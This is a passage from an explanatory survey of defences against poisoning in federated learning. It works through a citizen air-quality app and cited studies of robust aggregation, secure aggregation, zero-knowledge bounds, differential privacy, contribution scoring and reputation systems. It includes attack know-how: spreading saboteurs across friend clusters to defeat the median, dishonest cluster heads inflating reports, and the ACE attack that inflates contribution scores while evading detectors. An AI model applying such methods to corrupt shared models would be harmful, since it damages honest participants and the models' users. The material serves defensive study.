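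EnCAgg's lead at 60% is less surprising given that most of the other methods assume an honest majority, while EnCAgg starts with the names of some honest clients. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against EnCAgg itself. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg's accuracy under this attack was 94.7%, compared with about 70% to 76% for the other methods. These figures must come from the easier MNIST digits, on which EnCAgg had scored about 98% against the ordinary attacks, so the tailored attack lowered its accuracy by about three points. The other methods had an easier test because the attack was not designed against them.

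The air-quality project could name its founders as the known honest clients, but a thief who took over a founder's account would then help define what honest updates look like. Also, if all the founders live beside the park, their updates will be similar, and the range treated as honest will be too narrow to include updates from the ring-road friends. The project should choose its reference clients from different districts and circles of friends.

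The stepping stones are meant to save honest outliers, but they helped little in the tests. On a news-recommendation dataset with 10% of clients malicious, removing the stepping stones lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. Either few honest clients were outliers, or losing them hardly changed the average over all users. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well the model worked for the clients that the server discarded, which is what would matter to a group of friends on the ring road.

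### Why the rankings disagree

Results from different papers are hard to combine. In the table above, Krum scores 11 points higher than the median without an attack. In Jiang and colleagues' earlier comparison, also on CIFAR-10, the median scored at least twice as high as Krum. The two experiments differed in the network, the number of clients, the division of the images and the measure of success, and any of these differences may have reversed the ranking. Raj and colleagues criticize this inconsistency in their 2026 survey and say it makes it hard to judge whether a method suits a real application.

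Many tests of defences are also too easy. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% relied only on MNIST, about half used evenly mixed data, and about 40% tried only simple attacks such as label flipping or random noise. Only 4% reported how the model performed for individual clients. Simple attacks are realistic for the air-quality project, whose saboteurs would mostly press the wrong button, but evenly mixed data are not. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues name uneven data as a condition that undermines robust aggregation.

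The number of clients also matters. Khan and colleagues tested the plain mean on questions from the website Stack Overflow, with more than 300,000 users as clients. When fewer than 2% were malicious, the attack had no effect. This supports the earlier argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that very large systems need little protection from untargeted attacks. It doesn't show that a project with forty phones is safe, because a single malicious phone would be 2.5% of the clients.

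None of the experiments in this section gave the clients a social structure. Tolpegin et al., Peng et al. and Zhang et al. divided images among clients who had no ties to each other. Khan et al. used real people's writing in some tests, but no data about their friendships.

One of the ways Khan and colleagues divided the images happens to roughly resemble recruitment through friends. It puts clients into groups whose members hold similar data, as friends in one district might. At the most uneven setting, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy with this division, compared with 59% when every client's data differed in its own way. Similar data within a group may therefore be less harmful than the ring-road example suggests. But the groups were of similar size, so no small circle of friends faced a large majority. The set-up also did not concentrate the malicious clients in one group, whereas an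 attacker who recruits through friends would.

The earlier experiment by Arazzi and colleagues used real social links, but the damage spread through items that neighbours borrowed from each other. It therefore does not show how well the median or Krum would work when contributors only refer one another.

Researchers could test these rules directly with existing data. They could take a friendship network already used in Sybil studies, give neighbours similar images, and place all the label flippers in one circle of friends. Repeating the test with an honest circle that holds unusual images would show how often each rule wrongly excludes or limits honest contributors' updates.

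## When groups or encryption hide individual contributions

An update can reveal private data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct training examples from individual clients' updates. Many designs therefore hide each update from the server, either inside a sum or under random noise. But the detectors and robust rules in the previous section need each update separately, so a project that hides Jonas's update to protect his privacy also hides his flipped labels.

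### Friends who combine their updates first

Wang and colleagues propose social clusters in which a head forwards only the members' combined update. The head is the member with the most neighbours in the cluster, and any direct trust above zero makes two people neighbours. When members' trust in the head is below the threshold of 0.7, they add more noise the less they trust the head. Mina, whose trust in Jonas was 0.544 in the earlier example, would add noise of scale 0.15 if he were the head. Someone who trains alone on handwritten digits adds noise of scale 0.6.

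Clusters form as each person asks to join the one that would pay them most, and a cluster accepts a newcomer only if no current member would earn less. Wang and colleagues simulated this with 100 people drawn from the Facebook graph of 4,039 users. The people started in 40 random clusters and, after seven rounds of moves, settled into 25 with about four members each. A single large cluster does not form because communication overhead grows with its size and few people trust the same head.

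The head weights each update by its quality, which also determines the member's pay. Wang and colleagues calculate quality from how much noise a member adds and how unevenly the data are spread, which the server can estimate with a questionnaire. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are right. With the values they fitted for handwritten digits, a member who adds no noise has a quality of about 97, compared with about 62 for a person who trains alone. If Jonas's friends trust him and he flips his labels, his update counts more than one and a half times as much as that of an honest person who trains alone.

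Wang and colleagues leave poisoning out of scope but suggest defending against it with an existing robust aggregation rule. They do not say where the rule should run. The cluster head could compare four individual updates, while the server could compare only whole clusters.

### One bad member in a cluster of four

Suppose the forty phones in the air-quality project form ten clusters of four with equal weights. As before, honest training raises a parameter by 0.20 and training on flipped labels lowers it by 0.40. A cluster with three honest members and Jonas sends

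$$\frac{3 \times 0.20 - 0.40}{4} = 0.05$$

The server receives nine cluster averages of +0.20 and one of +0.05. The average of all ten is +0.185, the same as without clusters, so grouping doesn't weaken the poison. It makes the poison harder to find, because Jonas's update is 0.60 from the honest value but his cluster's average is only 0.15 from it.

Averaging also shrinks the variation among honest updates, but by less. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.10, Jonas's update alone would be six standard deviations from the others. Averages of four unrelated people's updates have a standard deviation of 0.05, so his cluster would be three away. But friends' updates tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.079, and Jonas's cluster is only 1.9 standard deviations away. If the variation follows a normal curve, at least one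 of the nine honest clusters would look that low in nearly a quarter of all rounds.

The effect also depends on where the bad contributors sit:

| Bad phones among forty | Mean | Median of the ten clusters | Median of the forty phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.185 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Four, all in one cluster | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Six, each in a different cluster | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

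Four accomplices in one cluster send −0.40, which is easy to spot, although an honest cluster beside the ring road might send the same value. Six saboteurs spread across six clusters make up only 15% of the phones but affect most of the clusters, so the median does worse than the mean. An attacker would therefore do best to place each phone in a different circle of friends.

### What a dishonest cluster head could do

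Besides the combination, the head reports the cluster's total quality. If $U_j$ is the quality-weighted sum of the updates in cluster $j$ and $Q_j$ is its total quality, the server changes the model by

$$\frac{\sum_j U_j}{\sum_j Q_j}$$

If every member has a quality of 1, an honest cluster reports a sum of 0.80 and a quality of 4. A dishonest head can discard the friends' updates and report a sum of −1.60, as if all four had flipped their labels. The parameter then rises by 0.14. If the head instead reports a sum of −16 and a quality of 40, the parameter falls by 0.12. Overstating quality works like claiming too many examples, but the server has even less to check it against.

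The friends in a cluster would probably not notice if its head tampered with their combined update, because they get back only the new shared model, which mixes the work of ten clusters. The head can also read their raw updates, as can anyone who takes over the head's account. Becoming head requires contacts throughout the cluster, and a saboteur who has been making friends there may already have them.

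To expose a false report, the server could publish what it received from each cluster, and the members could recompute the combination from their own updates. They would have to show one another these updates, which would give up some of the privacy the cluster offers. Cryptographers have worked on the related problem of a server that combines updates dishonestly. *EIFL* (2026), which is about protecting the model against an untrusted server, cites several protocols for verifiable aggregation. These protocols might be adapted to cluster heads, which also combine updates and could do so dishonestly.

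### Masks that cancel

With secure aggregation, clients don't have to trust a head with their raw updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total.

Ana, Ben and Chloe's updates to one parameter were 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10, or 50, 20 and −10 in hundredths. Ana and Ben share the secret number 370, Ana and Chloe share 815, and Ben and Chloe share 642. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 1,000, so a masked value could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

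| Client | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 + 370 + 815 | 235 |
| Ben | 20 − 370 + 642 | 292 |
| Chloe | −10 − 815 − 642 | 533 |

The three values add up to 1,060, which leaves 60. The server can compute that the updates sum to 0.60 and average 0.20, but it cannot infer anything about Ana's 50 from her 235.

In a larger project, every client would need to share a secret with every other client. *Armadillo* (2025) describes a version in which each of $n$ clients shares secrets with only about $\log n$ others and adds its own mask as well. If Chloe's battery dies before she sends anything, the masks she shares with others no longer cancel, so the protocol has the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the missing masks.

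If Jonas replaces Ben and sends −0.40, the server again receives a masked number that doesn't reveal his update. It can still test the combined model and may notice that the model has become worse, but it can't tell whose update made it worse. Lycklama and colleagues add that the basic protocol doesn't guarantee a correct sum, since a client who uses inconsistent masks can change the total arbitrarily.

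### Proving that a hidden update is small

Robust rules such as the median would require the clients to jointly perform a long calculation on encrypted numbers. Lycklama and colleagues consider this too demanding to be practical and use a simpler check instead, in which each client proves that its hidden update is below a size limit.

The client first seals each parameter change $w$ in a commitment, $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's mask. The commitment hides $w$, and the client can't change $w$ afterwards. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

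$$(g^{w_1}h^{r_1})(g^{w_2}h^{r_2}) = g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server can therefore combine sealed updates without opening them. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, the proof shows that every parameter change is below a bound, or that the length of the whole update is.

Clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median. In the example with ten contributors, the median is 0.20 and the bound is 0.30. Someone trying to forge −5.80 could send at most −0.30, so the parameter would rise by 0.15 instead of falling by 0.40. The app shortens any update that exceeds the bound, including those from honest users, so Jonas's −0.40 becomes −0.30 and passes. The proof covers only the size of the update, not its direction or the labels behind it.

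Lycklama and colleagues tested which attacks still work under the bound. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, 40 of 100 clients took part in each round, and one of the 40 was always malicious, the same proportion as one bad phone in the air-quality project. Without a bound, the attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update a hundredfold. With the bound, an attack meant to make the model label green cars, a fairly common kind of image, as birds had a success rate below 10% throughout training.

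An attack on rare images did better. The attacker labelled images of one airline's aeroplanes, which were absent from the original dataset, as trucks and reached 50% success after 500 rounds despite the bound. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the attacker labelled sevens with a crossbar as ones and reached 50% after 75 rounds. Honest clients had few such images to correct the model with. Adding an artificial pattern to common images had much the same effect as choosing rare ones.

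Lycklama and colleagues expect such gradual attacks to be uncommon in large systems, because these rarely pick the same phone twice. But the factory owner in the air-quality project has a permanent place in training. If few honest contributors measure Harbour Street, the owner also has a rare target and doesn't need to send a large update.

The proofs also add a lot of overhead, which the table shows for 48 clients training a network with 273,000 parameters. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two times that exceed 2,000 seconds.

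| Protection | Time per round | Data volume relative to secure aggregation | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 s | 1 | 86% |
| Bound on every parameter | 2,216 s | 24 | 85% |
| The same, with spot checks | 131 s | 24 | 85% |
| Bound on the length of the update | 2,250 s | 36 | 85% |
| The same, with a compressed update | 208 s | 5 | 82% |

The server randomly picks which parameters to spot-check after the client has sealed them all. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the bound, checking about 3,700 of the 273,000 has a one in 100 million chance of missing the violation. An attacker who changes very few parameters could still escape detection, though Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

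ACORN is a related protocol that also combines masked updates with zero-knowledge proofs about them, as *OLYMPIA* (2023) explains. According to *Armadillo*, a simpler version of ACORN called ACORN-detect lets the server detect cheating but does not guarantee that the round produces a result. A single saboteur could therefore stop the project by cheating in every round.

### Letting other clients do the checking

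Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, designed a protocol that removes bad updates and carries on. It also allows checks other than size:

1. The server publishes a test that every update must pass.
2. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes, into encrypted shares for the other clients. A few shares together reveal nothing.
3. The other clients check their shares and report to the server, which can correct for a limited number of false reports.
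4. The server excludes the clients that failed. The rest add up the shares they hold, and the server reconstructs only the total.

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for MNIST digits and 20.5 seconds for CIFAR-10 photographs. Each client exchanged 13 MB of data per round for MNIST and 132 MB for CIFAR-10. The researchers kept the times and data volumes this low by compressing the updates heavily, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7%.

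The test can check an update's direction as well as its size, for instance by comparing it with an update that the server computes from clean data. This might catch Jonas, but like FLTrust it needs clean data that represent the whole city. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 clean images to set the thresholds in their tests, far more than the 4,000 examples on all forty air-quality phones combined. The protocol also checks each update separately, so it can't run FoolsGold or compute a median. An earlier protocol, BREA, compares clients, but it reveals the distances between their updates and took about five times as long with 100 clients.

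In a group of $n$ clients, EIFFeL's guarantee requires the number of malicious clients to be smaller than $(n-1)/3$, rounded down. With 40 phones, it allows 12 malicious clients, enough to cover all ten people who joined through friends. In a cluster of four, it allows none. A group needs at least seven members to tolerate one malicious client, so the protocol suits the whole project better than the small circles that Wang and colleagues found.

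### Noise that hides poison

With local differential privacy, each client adds random noise before sending anything. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, define it by comparing two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example. For every possible report $y$, the noisy procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(x') = y]$$

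A small $\epsilon$ means strong privacy and a lot of noise. At $\epsilon = 0.75$, adding one example can make a report at most about twice as likely. At $\epsilon = 13$, the factor is about 440,000, so the privacy guarantee is very weak.

Noise makes a single update hard to judge. If every phone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.60, an honest +0.20 and a poisoned −0.40 are only one standard deviation apart. A server that averaged the same phone's updates over 36 rounds would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10 and could tell the two apart, if Jonas flipped the same labels each time. But averaging also recovers information that the noise should hide, and total privacy loss grows with every round.

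In the 2025 experiments, two of 20 clients were malicious and the server took a plain mean. The table shows the percentage of test images the model got wrong. In both attacks on the right, the attackers added the required noise, so a check for that noise would not have caught them.

| Dataset | No attack | Random updates | Training in reverse | Reverse training, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
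| Fashion-MNIST | 22.4 | 40.0 | 55.9 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 36.8 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 90.0 |

Training in reverse means changing the model to increase its error. In the scaled-up version, the attackers estimate what honest clients will send and multiply their deviation from that estimate by ten, which is the total number of clients divided by the number of malicious ones. Guessing would give an error of 90%. All of these are model-poisoning attacks, and the researchers did not test ordinary label flipping. Requiring proof that each update is within a size limit, as RoFL does, should stop most of the scaling.

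Robust rules helped against these simple attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the most typical updates, kept the error at about 31% or lower. An attacker who could see the honest clients' reports and tailored its updates to the rule was much more effective. Against Multi-Krum, three malicious clients out of 20 generally raised the error above 60% under two of the three privacy methods tested.

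More noise made the model easier to attack. At $\epsilon = 0.75$, an attacker controlling 5% to 10% of clients could mount a highly effective attack with those two methods, even when a robust rule was used. The noise itself may have caused some of the damage, because heavy noise also weakens a model that nobody attacks. Still, the settings that resisted attacks best provided little formal privacy. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used an $\epsilon$ of 85 with the same two methods.

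Uneven data had mixed effects, so a designer can't assume they will either help or hurt. Two malicious clients could stop the model from learning under Multi-Krum when the data were uneven. But three malicious clients did relatively little damage under the trimmed mean when the data were most uneven, lowering accuracy by about ten points in one method. Wang, Tong and colleagues suggest that the trimmed mean discarded much of what these clients sent because the clients' own data were so lopsided. Khan and colleagues found the opposite for the trimmed mean without noise.

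Noise can also protect a model. Lycklama and colleagues expect it to weaken backdoors based on rare examples, because it limits how well a model memorises them. This should work best against someone like Jonas, who poisons only the data, because the genuine app would still limit the effect of each false example and add noise to the result. An attacker who controls the app can skip both steps.

### Checking without giving up all privacy

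The easiest remedy is to check updates inside the cluster, where the head already has them in raw form. Friends who measure the same streets should send similar updates, so a lone saboteur is easier to spot among them than in the whole project. If three friends send +0.20 and one sends −0.40, the median is still +0.20. But the check can fail if two of the four are saboteurs, it won't reveal a mistake that all the friends share, and it depends on the head being honest. The head may also have to accuse a friend based on a few numbers.

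A server that compares clusters doesn't need to trust the cluster heads, but it can't exclude Jonas without also excluding the three honest friends in his cluster. If one cluster is unusual for several rounds, the project could check its members one by one instead of excluding them all.

Another option is to regroup the phones at random in every round and use secure aggregation within each group. Groups that contain Jonas average 0.05, while groups that contain any other given phone average about 0.19, because Jonas is only occasionally among them. With the variation among honest phones assumed earlier, the difference is nearly three standard deviations after one round and about eight after nine rounds, so Jonas would stand out without anyone seeing his update.

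The same arithmetic could also expose honest people's updates. If everyone's update stayed the same, ten group sums per round could in principle reveal all forty updates after five rounds. Real updates change, which protects people somewhat, but the project would still have to limit how often it regroups them. Regrouping would also put people with strangers, so they could no longer trust their group on the basis of friendship.

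Two servers run by separate organisations could share the checking, so that neither could read an update alone. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. A city council and a university might find it easier to do for forty phones, though both would have to maintain a server and promise not to pool the data they receive.

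Trusted hardware comes closest to combining privacy with inspection. Wang and colleagues mention that a protected processor, such as Intel's SGX or ARM's TrustZone, could replace the human cluster head. It could decrypt the updates, run a median or FoolsGold on them and release only the result, without the overhead of proofs. Participants would have to trust the manufacturer and the program, and a flaw in the processor or the program could expose everyone's updates.

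Google had moved in this direction by 2026 with the keyboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, which trains the model inside protected server hardware. A program running inside such hardware could in principle check individual labels as well as updates. For instance, it could compare Jonas's readings from Harbour Street with those of people outside his circle, if any of them had measured the street.

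## Measuring influence, keeping reputations and paying for referrals

Detectors and robust rules compare updates with one another, so they can wrongly flag an unusual contributor as harmful. A server with reliable test data can instead apply an update and check whether the model's predictions improve. The project can then use the result to decide how much weight contributors get in later rounds, how much they earn, and whether their recruiters earn anything.

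### Three ways to measure a contribution

Suppose Ana, Ben and Jonas send updates, and Jonas has flipped his labels. The server builds a model from every combination of the three updates and tests each model on the same clean readings. Let $v(S)$ be the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the server combines the updates of group $S$.

| Updates combined | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
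| None | 0 |
| Ana | +6 |
| Ben | +6 |
| Jonas | −6 |
| Ana and Ben | +8 |
| Ana and Jonas | 0 |
| Ben and Jonas | 0 |
| All three | +5 |

A before-and-after test applies one person's update to the current model, which gives Jonas −6. Leave-one-out compares the model built from everyone's updates with the model built without his, which gives 5 − 8, or −3. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a person's effect over every order in which the group could form:

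$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all contributors. Jonas lowers accuracy by 6 points if he joins first or second and by 3 if he joins last. The three positions are equally likely, so his Shapley value is the average, −5. Ana and Ben get +5 each.

The three Shapley values add up to the model's total gain of 5, which makes them convenient for dividing a fixed sum of money, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 7. Leave-one-out can also undervalue friends who hold the same data. If Mina and Chloe measured the same streets, removing either one may change nothing, so both score zero even though the model needs data from one of them. Similarly, if two accomplices plant the same error, removing only one may change nothing, so both can escape detection.

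The drawback of the Shapley value is how much computation it requires. For forty phones, a before-and-after test or leave-one-out requires 41 models, while an exact Shapley value requires about 1.1 trillion. For this reason, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) used only ten clients in the main experiments of *ACE*, a study of attacks on contribution measures.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* that approximations need less computation, but still a lot. They consider the test data a bigger obstacle, because nobody knows in advance which data will resemble the data the model will later be used on. Xu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for the server. For the MNIST digits, that is 12,000 images, three times the number of readings in the air-quality project.

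### When test scores miss the damage

A backdoor hardly affects an ordinary test, because none of the test photographs contains the trigger. The server could add photographs with a red sticker in the corner, but only if it already knew that the attacker was using one. A factory owner who flips the labels for a single street may still get a positive score. If the owner's other readings raise accuracy by 5 points, the false ones take away at most the 2 points that Harbour Street is worth in the test.

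Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, tested this weakness in AutoDFL, a system that ranks updates by how much they improve the model on test data. In each round it kept the best 13 of 20 updates, and six of the 20 clients were malicious. When the attackers tried to ruin a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, AutoDFL rejected 99% of their updates. When they planted a backdoor in a model that recognises traffic signs, it rejected only 18% with evenly mixed data, compared with the 35% expected from discarding seven updates at random. The backdoored updates presumably scored well on ordinary signs and so pushed honest updates out of the top 13.

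### Scoring high without training

A contributor can also raise their score without having good data. A client that uses ACE, the attack by Xu and colleagues, does no training. It predicts the next change in the shared model from the last few versions and sends that prediction as its update. The formula is the same one FLDetector uses to predict a client's update. If the prediction seems unreliable, the client sends the previous change with a little random noise added.

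The researchers had the client with the lowest contribution use the ACE attack, and tested it against five measures of contribution, including leave-one-out and a version of the Shapley value. In one test on CIFAR-10, the clients held different amounts of data and the server scored them by how closely their updates matched the combined update. The attack raised the client's share of the total contribution from 4.5% to 19.6%. If a fixed payment were divided by these scores, the attacker's gain would come out of the other clients' shares. The attacker had the highest score in 14 of 18 tests with 10, 20 or 50 clients.

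ACE lowered the model's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points compared with no attack, and in several tests accuracy rose. This is plausible because the prediction is based on everyone else's training and can be better than an update from poor data. The prediction is also much faster than honest training, taking 0.004 seconds a round on CIFAR-10 compared with 1.10 seconds.

Xu and colleagues then tried to catch the attacker with five detection methods, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. They gave the server the number of malicious updates to look for. No method found the attacker in more than two of the 60 rounds, while picking one of the ten clients at random would have found it in about six. The methods flag updates that are unusually different from or similar to the others, and ACE's updates don't stand out in either way.

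ACE is a form of free-riding and does little harm to the model by itself. But a saboteur could use it to build a high score with little effort and start poisoning later. Xu and colleagues did not test this combination. The attack requires control of the training software, so the air-quality project could make it harder by checking that each phone runs the genuine app.

Lv and colleagues propose a measure that needs no test data and rewards people whose updates help to predict other people's. Suppose Ana's and Ben's values for the same parameter agree in the expected way 70% of the time, and their values for two unrelated parameters agree that way 50% of the time by chance. Ana's contribution is the difference, 0.20. A free-rider who sends random numbers gets about 50% in both cases and scores roughly zero. When such free-riders made up 25% of the users, they substantially worsened a product-recommendation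 model trained on data from the shopping site Taobao.

However, the method rewards agreement even when people agree on something false. Ten friends whose cheap sensors all read low would confirm one another's updates. An ACE user would probably score well too, because a good prediction of the shared model also predicts the other contributors' updates.

### From single scores to a reputation

A score from one round depends partly on luck, so many systems keep a running one. Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, describe a reputation system for peers who train without a central server. Each participant does the following in every round:

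1. It scores each neighbour's model by its similarity to the participant's own model, the share of parameters that changed, how late it arrived and how many messages the neighbour sent.
2. It averages the new score with the neighbour's past reputation, and can also include what other neighbours think.
3. It ignores models from neighbours whose reputation is below a threshold and weights the others by reputation.

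Suppose Jonas has a reputation of 0.8 with Mina and gets a new score of 0.3. If his old reputation counts for 60%, his reputation falls to 0.60. If Mina's other neighbours rate him at 0.9 on average and their opinion counts for 30%, it rises to 0.69. Friends who vouch for Jonas can therefore reduce the effect of a bad update that Mina has seen for herself.

In tests with up to 25 participants and uneven data, RepuNet detected bad participants with an F1 score above 95% on MNIST and about 76% on CIFAR-10. A score of 76% could mean that nearly one accusation in four is wrong and that nearly one bad participant in four goes unnoticed. The system is designed to counter manipulated models, delays and floods of messages, but not fake accounts. Its similarity score could also penalise an honest neighbour with unusual data.

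Participants can collude to exploit a system that relies on their ratings of each other. *GOLIATH* (2025), a framework for collecting traffic data, gives less credit to participants who keep dealing with the same few neighbours, as colluders do when they raise each other's ratings. But honest neighbours also deal with each other repeatedly, so its designers had to compromise. A project that recruits contributors through their friends would face this problem all the time.

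Bouchiha and Blanc base reputation on whether a filter accepts a contributor's updates. Their filter averages each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to updates from reputable contributors, and then runs Multi-Krum. They tested it in a simulation with openly recruited workers and no social ties. In one test, the attackers behaved well until round 60 and then planted a backdoor. The filter caught 98% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 13% of the honest ones.

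The same filter without reputation gave the same figures, so the running score added little in this test. The filter caught 96% of malicious updates with 20 clients, but only 86% with 100.

### Newcomers, relapses and new names

A reputation system has to give newcomers a starting score, and every choice has a drawback. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), everybody starts at the maximum of 1. The server multiplies every participant's reputation by a penalty below 1 after a round that makes the model worse, and by a recovery factor slightly above 1 after a good round. If the penalty were 0.5 and the recovery factor 1.1, an honest contributor who shared a round with a saboteur would need eight good rounds to recover fully.

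This method identifies a saboteur only if different people take part in different rounds. In the air-quality project, all forty phones take part every time, so a bad round would lower everybody's reputation equally. A high starting score also rewards people for coming back under a new name. If Jonas's reputation has fallen to 0.5, he can return to 1 by opening another account, as long as someone recommends the new account.

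*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) gives newcomers a reputation of zero, so taking a new name does not help anyone escape a bad record. But honest newcomers must build up a reputation slowly. The system was also slow to recognise when a participant's behaviour got worse. One simulated participant turned malicious in training round 100, but their reputation did not settle at the level of other bad participants until about round 260. Even after the system had stabilised, about one in five of the updates it discarded were good.

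*MultiRepFL*, a student project, uses a queue to give newcomers a chance, so that people with high reputations do not take every place. It also considers the type of task, because someone may behave well on one type and attack another. This reduced how often the system chose such attackers for the tasks they wanted to sabotage, from 67.5% to 27%. The figure for free-riders fell from 75.5% to 26.5%. The air-quality project could likewise avoid treating a good record of measuring street noise as evidence that someone labels air quality correctly.

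Attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour are harder to deal with. Some calculate how long they must behave well to restore their reputation before they attack again, as *Agentic-SecPBFT* (2026) describes for wireless networks. Bouchiha and Blanc slow this recovery by keeping less of the old reputation after a bad task than after a good one. Let $R$ be the reputation and $L$ the score for the latest task:

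$$R_{\text{new}} = k R_{\text{old}} + (1-k) L$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.7 after a good task and 0.4 after a bad one. If Jonas has a reputation of 0.9 and scores 0.1 on a task, his reputation falls to 0.42. He then needs to score 0.9 on three tasks to bring it back above 0.7. This limits how often he can attack, but he could still attack in every fourth task.

In the full formula, $k$ also grows with the number of tasks a person has completed. A newcomer's reputation is therefore close to the score for their latest task, and somebody who returns under a new name can regain a high reputation with one good task. The project could require a minimum number of completed tasks as well as a high score. One common rule calculates reputation as $(g+1)/(g+b+2)$, where $g$ and $b$ are the numbers of good and bad contributions. This starts at 0.50 and, if there are no bad contributions, reaches 0.67 after one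 good contribution and 0.92 after ten.

A mistaken reputation does more harm when more decisions depend on it. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), tested on 1,000 machines, reputation determines who takes part, how much their updates count and how much say they have in approving new models. An attacker who patiently builds a good reputation could therefore influence both the training and the approval of new models. The system scores models on a public set of test examples, so the server doesn't need to keep private data, but an attacker can prepare for the test.

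### Halving the reward up the referral chain

A project that pays for referrals must decide how much to pay and to whom. In 2009, DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered a prize to the first team to find them all. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), paid the person who found a balloon, half as much to whoever had recruited the finder, half of that to whoever had recruited that recruiter, and so on.

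Suppose Mina recruits Jonas, Jonas recruits Chloe, and Chloe recruits Leo, who finds a balloon. Leo gets 2,000 dollars, Chloe 1,000, Jonas 500 and Mina 250, a total of 3,750. Each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited, so the total stays below 4,000 dollars however long the chain is. Unlike a fixed fee for each new member, this rule pays recruiters only if someone further down the chain finds a balloon.

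Even so, 124 of the 186 sightings reported to the team were wrong, through sabotage or honest mistakes, according to *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012). Sorting out the false reports was probably the most decisive part of the contest. The organisers could ring a participant or check whether a location made sense, and a true sighting was easy to confirm. A federated project can't confirm an update in this way, so it may pay the whole referral chain for one that later turns out to contain a backdoor.

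UC San Diego's *Making Crowdsourcing More Reliable* describes a later team that also paid one dollar for each recruit, up to 2,000 people. Such payments can attract people quickly, but they reward recruiters even if the newcomers contribute nothing useful.

### Should a referrer pay for a bad referral?

Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that recruiters should check their recruits' reports and pay a penalty if they pass on a false one. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $h$ the chance that a report is false and $F$ the penalty. A recruiter who cares only about money will check when

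$$c < hF$$

If a check costs 20 dollars and two thirds of the reports are false, as in the balloon contest, a penalty just above 30 dollars is enough. The penalty has to be higher when false reports are rarer, because a recruiter who skips the check will probably not be penalised. Suppose Mina has to spend an hour with Jonas beside a monitoring station to check him, and she values that hour at 10 euros. If one recruit in forty is bad, the penalty must exceed 400 euros.

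The recruiter also has to earn enough to make checking worthwhile. If the recruiter earns a reward $r$ only for true reports, $(1-h)r$ must be at least $c$. With the same figures, Mina would need more than 10 euros for a referral, so she would not check anyone for a one-euro fee.

Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that halving the reward at each step is the cheapest way to meet this condition among rules that pass a share up the chain. Under this rule, the person who recruited the finder gets a quarter of the maximum total, however long the chain is. Any other split gives some possible recruiter a smaller share, so the organiser has to increase the whole reward to make that person check.

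The proof assumes that a recruiter can tell for certain whether a report is true, and that people send false reports by mistake or for no reason. In federated learning, Mina usually has no way to check Jonas's labels. If she is his accomplice, she will not want to. Naroditskiy and colleagues leave malicious reports for later work.

The best argument for making recruiters share the risk is that, in the job-referral experiments described earlier, people chose better recruits when their own pay depended on how those recruits performed. One argument against fines is that detectors accuse many honest people. With one saboteur among forty phones, a detector as accurate as the filter in Bouchiha and Blanc's test would flag about five honest contributors in a round. Many of the fines would fall on people who had referred good contributors, perhaps friends on the ring road. Mina could also be fined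 if a thief took over Jonas's account, which she cannot prevent.

A bonus for good results is therefore more reasonable than a fine. The project could hold back Mina's referral fee until Jonas has sent one reading from an official monitoring station and completed several rounds without a confirmed problem. She would lose the fee if he turned out to be careless, but would not owe money for something she could not have seen.

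### Paying for data that look informative

Another approach is to pay contributors according to how much their data add to the collection. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Collaborative Data Acquisition*, designed a payment rule of this kind for a buyer who collects data through a social network. The data go directly to the buyer, so this is not federated learning.

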